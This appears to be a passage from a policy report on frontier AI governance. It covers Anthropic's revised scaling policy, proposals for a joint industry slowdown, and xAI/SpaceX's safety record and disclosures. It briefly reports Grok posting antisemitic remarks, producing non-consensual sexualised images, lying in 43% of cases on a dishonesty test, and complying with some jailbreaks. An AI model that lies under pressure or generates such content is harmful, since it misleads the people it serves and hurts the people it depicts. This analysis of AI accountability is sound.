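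### A promise to pause, withdrawn

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sets out how the company will deal with catastrophic risks from its models. The original version sorted models into safety levels and required stronger safeguards at each higher level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

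Anthropic had loosened the policy before. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, it narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect the model against some of the most capable insiders. The timing suggests that Anthropic changed the standard because it could not meet it in time. A safety requirement is a much weaker check on releases if the company can relax it days before a launch.

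Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without the promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review of some reports. An appendix covers commitments that depend on competitors. *Time* reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

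The company gave competition as its main reason. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models while others carried on. Anthropic had raised $30 billion less than two weeks earlier, so a shortage of cash cannot explain the change.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argued that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing even if others did not.

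A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that the earlier policy had read as unconditional, and that if Anthropic had meant to keep its promise only while others made the same one, it could have said so. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also treats the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to proceed when that would be dangerous.

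Karnofsky is right that the old policy allowed revisions, but that does not answer the criticism. People wanted the promise precisely because they expected competition to make pausing expensive, and a company that drops the promise when competition becomes intense has kept it only while pausing would have been cheap.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the Centre for the Governance of AI, is more sympathetic. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow, and it welcomes the new reports, although they still rely largely on Anthropic's own account. It also warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. OpenAI's framework already had an exception for competition.

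Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, the fourth new version in less than five months. Frequent changes can fix mistakes, but they also make it harder for outsiders to hold the company to any one version. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview out of caution while Version 3.1 was in force, but the company said that the policy had not required the restriction, so its managers could have chosen otherwise.

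### Slowing down only together

Anthropic says that AI development may need to slow down, but it will not act alone on most measures to slow it. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company whatever its rivals do. The other measures would have to apply to the whole industry.

Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that governments require risk assessments and outside testing, and be able to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

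Gan's model of an AI race supports the case for a common rule rather than one company slowing down alone. Evaluators inside every company would also help companies hold each other to a slower pace, because new capabilities would be harder to hide.

Companies may also need a government to set the rule, because an agreement among competitors could break antitrust law. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

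David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was seeking rules to protect itself from competitors. Anthropic could certainly gain from the plan. A company with $131 billion can afford assessments and waiting periods more easily than a startup can, and a wait that applied to everyone would help the leading developers keep their lead. The plan could still reduce risk even if it benefited Anthropic.

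A more serious objection is that Anthropic's business plan depends on the process Amodei wants to slow. Mowshowitz reports that the plan centres on using Claude to build better versions of Claude, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Without a common rule, the company's position allows it to continue at full speed while warning that everyone is going too fast.

OpenAI's pauses in August and September also weaken the claim that a company cannot stop alone, although they were short and followed failures of its own controls. Anthropic's cash would easily cover a 60-day wait, but the company would risk losing customers who can leave with almost no notice, while its computing bills stayed the same.

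## xAI before and after it joined SpaceX

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and built it around one chatbot, Grok. In February 2026, xAI became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company. xAI kept the same product and owner, but it went from depending heavily on Grok to belonging to a company with other large businesses. Only ten months have passed since the merger, and there is too little public evidence to show whether it made xAI more or less careful.

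### A startup with a rich owner

xAI lost a lot of money before the merger. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a draft prospectus from June 2026, gives an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 for what is now its AI segment, up from $1.6 billion in 2024. The segment includes X, the social network that xAI had bought in March 2025. X sells advertising, so Grok was not quite xAI's only product even then.

Investors were willing to cover the losses. xAI raised $20 billion in January 2026, about three times its operating loss for the previous year, although it was also spending billions on data centres. SpaceX had also invested in xAI before buying it. Unlike Character.AI, xAI was probably never close to running out of cash, so a cash shortage is a poor explanation for what it did in 2025.

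### Antisemitic posts and a late model card

On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks in posts on X. xAI apologised and blamed a change to the *system prompt*, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. One instruction xAI blamed was not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

xAI published its system prompts so that outsiders could see what it was telling Grok. But the software developer Simon Willison found that this instruction did not appear anywhere in the published history. Anyone who had relied on that history would have missed the change. After an earlier controversy over Grok's prompt, the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin had said that an employee made a change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". In that case, at least, xAI had no working release gate for the instructions given to a product that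 millions of people could use.

xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, the day after the antisemitic posts. A week later, Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had released Grok 4 and earlier models without publishing any safety tests. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the company had promised to be open about its risk assessments.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch. To test whether Grok would help with serious crimes, xAI gave it thousands of harmful requests in several languages and had another model grade the answers. Grok refused almost all of them, even when xAI added *jailbreaks*, tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. Its knowledge of biology was more worrying. Two versions of Grok 4 scored 60% and 71% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, compared with 22% for human experts. xAI called biology its area of highest concern and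 added filters to block help with biological weapons.

xAI tested the versions on sale in August, so the results do not show what it had checked before the July launch. The company had run most of the tests itself, although outsiders had assessed Grok's hacking ability and found it weaker than a human professional's. xAI also relied heavily on the system prompt to make Grok refuse harmful requests and tell the truth, only weeks after it had blamed a system prompt for the antisemitic posts.

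Microsoft wrote on its *Grok 4* page for cloud customers that it had found the model less aligned than the others it had evaluated and offered in the same way, with lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests. It still sold Grok 4, and included that warning.

xAI's rules for managing risk were late too. In February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft framework and promised an update within three months. The final version from xAI (2025) took six. One of its release conditions was that a model should lie in fewer than half the cases on a test that gives it a reason to be dishonest. Grok 4 lied in 43% and therefore passed. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the framework does very little to reduce risk. A comment in the discussion adds that a tendency to lie under pressure has almost nothing to do with the danger the test is supposed to measure.

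### Sexualised images

In late December 2025 and January 2026, people used Grok to turn photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images without their consent. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. xAI first limited image editing on X to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes.

SpaceX's prospectus describes the investigations that followed. In February 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission began a large inquiry into how xAI had handled Europeans' personal data, including children's. Other regulators and police forces were investigating, and victims had filed proposed class actions. As of December 2025, SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about the images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (Zeff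 and Dave, 2026).

xAI had made loose limits a selling point. Its image generator, Grok Imagine, had a "Spicy" mode for racier pictures. Competition for users could explain that choice, as could Musk's own views, and Meta had approved risky chatbot rules despite having a large business to protect. The episode is therefore only weak support for the idea that dependence on one product makes a company careless.

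### How SpaceX changed xAI's finances

SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026 and raised about $86 billion, according to RBC Capital Markets' *Space, the final frontier, repriced* (2026). It had $100 billion in cash and securities at the end of that month, according to The Primer Desk, which drew on the company's accounts. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX lost $541 million in the second quarter on revenue of $7.8 billion.

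The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reports that the AI segment lost $1.26 billion in the quarter, while Starlink, the satellite internet business, made an operating profit of $1.7 billion and was the only profitable segment. By revenue, SpaceX is clearly diversified and could survive without Grok. But it told investors that most of its value would come from AI, which makes it look much more dependent.

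SpaceX's AI business also rents computing power to other developers, so it does not depend only on Grok. One customer, apparently Anthropic, accounted for 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue, while the AI segment accounted for about a third. If all of that customer's payments were for computing, they made up more than half of the segment's revenue. SpaceX could therefore keep much of its AI income if Grok failed, and might rent more chips to Grok's rivals.

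### What SpaceX told investors about Grok

The prospectus warns that "Spicy" and a voice mode called "Unhinged" carry a higher risk of reputational harm, lawsuits and sexual images made without consent. Apple or Google could remove the company's apps from their stores. Regulators could also bar it from some markets, which the prospectus says has already happened. The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether such a ban would apply to all of SpaceX or only to xAI.

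In August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's assets in the country because of alleged violations by X. SpaceX did not own X at the time, and the only connection it describes between the companies is Musk. This suggests that Starlink was exposed to trouble at Musk's other companies even before the merger. The freeze is one of the clearest examples of spillover in any of these cases, although it came from a court rather than from customers who had lost trust.

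SpaceX knew about these risks but kept the modes. In March 2026, a month after the merger, Musk said that Grok Imagine would allow anything permitted in an R-rated film, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk*. In June, the prospectus still described both modes as current features.

SpaceX may have judged that it had little to lose. Someone who depends on Starlink in a remote area is unlikely to cancel it because of a chatbot's pictures. By August, the company had set aside $354 million for probable litigation losses, less than 0.4% of its cash and securities (MLex, 2026). That sum covers only losses that SpaceX considered probable and could estimate, and Swift (2026) reports that its legal disputes also include privacy and patent cases. Losing Starlink's licence in a large country would cost far more, but managers may have thought that unlikely.

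### Documentation after the merger

xAI's documentation had improved before SpaceX bought it. The company published xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) on the days it announced those models. After the merger, the unit took the name SpaceXAI. It launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, pointed out that it had done so without a model card.

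| Model | Announced | Date on model card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | Six weeks |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 19 September 2025 | None |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | None |
| Grok 4.5 (after the merger) | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | Six days |

There are too few models to judge reliably whether the merger made xAI more or less open. The company appears more open after the merger if Grok 4.5 is compared only with Grok 4, but less open if it is compared with Grok 4.1.

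The cards' contents also changed. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published two months after the merger, is still mainly about safety. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) states that its main purpose is to describe what the model can do, and it begins with pages of coding results. It is longer than the Grok 4 card, though, and covers more safety topics, including mental health. Under a broad range of jailbreaks, Grok 4.5 complied with 0.73% of the requests it should have refused.

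SpaceXAI also describes biological risk in less alarming terms. Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on the virology test, between the scores of the two versions of Grok 4, but the company calls the model's knowledge "solid but sub-threshold". The scores are not strictly comparable because xAI gave Grok 4 only the text questions.

Grok 4.5 produced no child sexual abuse material in SpaceXAI's tests. But it is mainly a text model, so the result is little evidence of whether the company has fixed Grok Imagine.

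There is even less evidence about outside testing. Outside companies ran several of Grok 4.5's coding and office-work tests, but the model card has no section on outside safety testing. Outsiders may still have tested the model's safety without SpaceXAI mentioning it in the card. The Grok 4 card is a weak basis for comparison because it mentioned outside tests of hacking only briefly.

### Launches and a missed hearing

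SpaceXAI first offered Grok 4.5 to developers and office workers and planned to add it to X and its consumer apps later. This was in effect a staged rollout, and at first it kept the new model off X, where Grok had caused the most trouble. However, the company was selling Grok 4.5 mainly as a tool for coding and other work, so it had a commercial reason to start with those customers.

SpaceX has also delayed models. Musk had promised Grok 4.7 for 12 September 2026, but IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026) reports that it was delayed, possibly because a flaw in its training made it give up too early on difficult tasks. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) announced the model on 21 September and described its safeguards as the company's best calibrated so far. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that Grok 4.8 took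 longer than planned partly because engineers rewrote the training software. SpaceX was evidently willing to delay a model to improve it, but neither case is evidence that it would do so for safety.

New York City's council subpoenaed Musk and SpaceX's AI unit to testify about AI safety on 5 October. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google sent representatives, but SpaceX did not. It agreed to appear on 16 October only after the council said it would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, according to Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026). Both single-product and diversified firms attended the first hearing, so SpaceX's absence probably had more to do with its leadership than with the number of its businesses.

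### Why the merger is hard to isolate

Musk ran xAI before the merger and SpaceX both before and after it. He is the person best placed to restrain Grok's developers. Unlike the senior managers who choose between projects at large drug companies, he is attached to the product, since he founded xAI and publicly defended Grok Imagine's loose limits. A merger with a company under different leadership would be a much better test of whether diversification makes a developer more careful.

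New laws that would have applied to xAI even if it had stayed independent could explain some of the changes in documentation. xAI (2025) dated a new risk framework 31 December 2025, the day before California began to require large developers to publish one. xAI (2026) revised it in June 2026 using terms from the European Union's code of practice. When SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 in August, it also published its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), in a format designed for European rules.

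The models also became more capable, so the company had more dangers to test for. Many of xAI's staff left around the time of the merger, and Musk said in March that the company was "being rebuilt from the foundations up", according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. New staff might test differently regardless of who owned the company.

Even SpaceX's frank description of Grok's risks may have little to do with the merger. xAI's managers may have had the same worries in 2025, when the company was private and did not have to publish a prospectus.

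### The White House commitments

On 3 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on deadlines for safety commitments they had made to the White House in September. By 31 December, each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set January deadlines for control standards and reviews by their boards. The commitments are voluntary, and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that there is no penalty for missing a deadline.

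An outside auditor could make a bigger difference at SpaceX than at some of the other companies, because Musk has so much influence over both the AI unit and its parent. But SpaceX will choose the auditor, and four weeks is very little time to hire one and arrange access to unreleased models. Since all six companies accepted the same commitments, any improvement in Grok's testing in 2027 could come from the audits rather than from SpaceX's other businesses.
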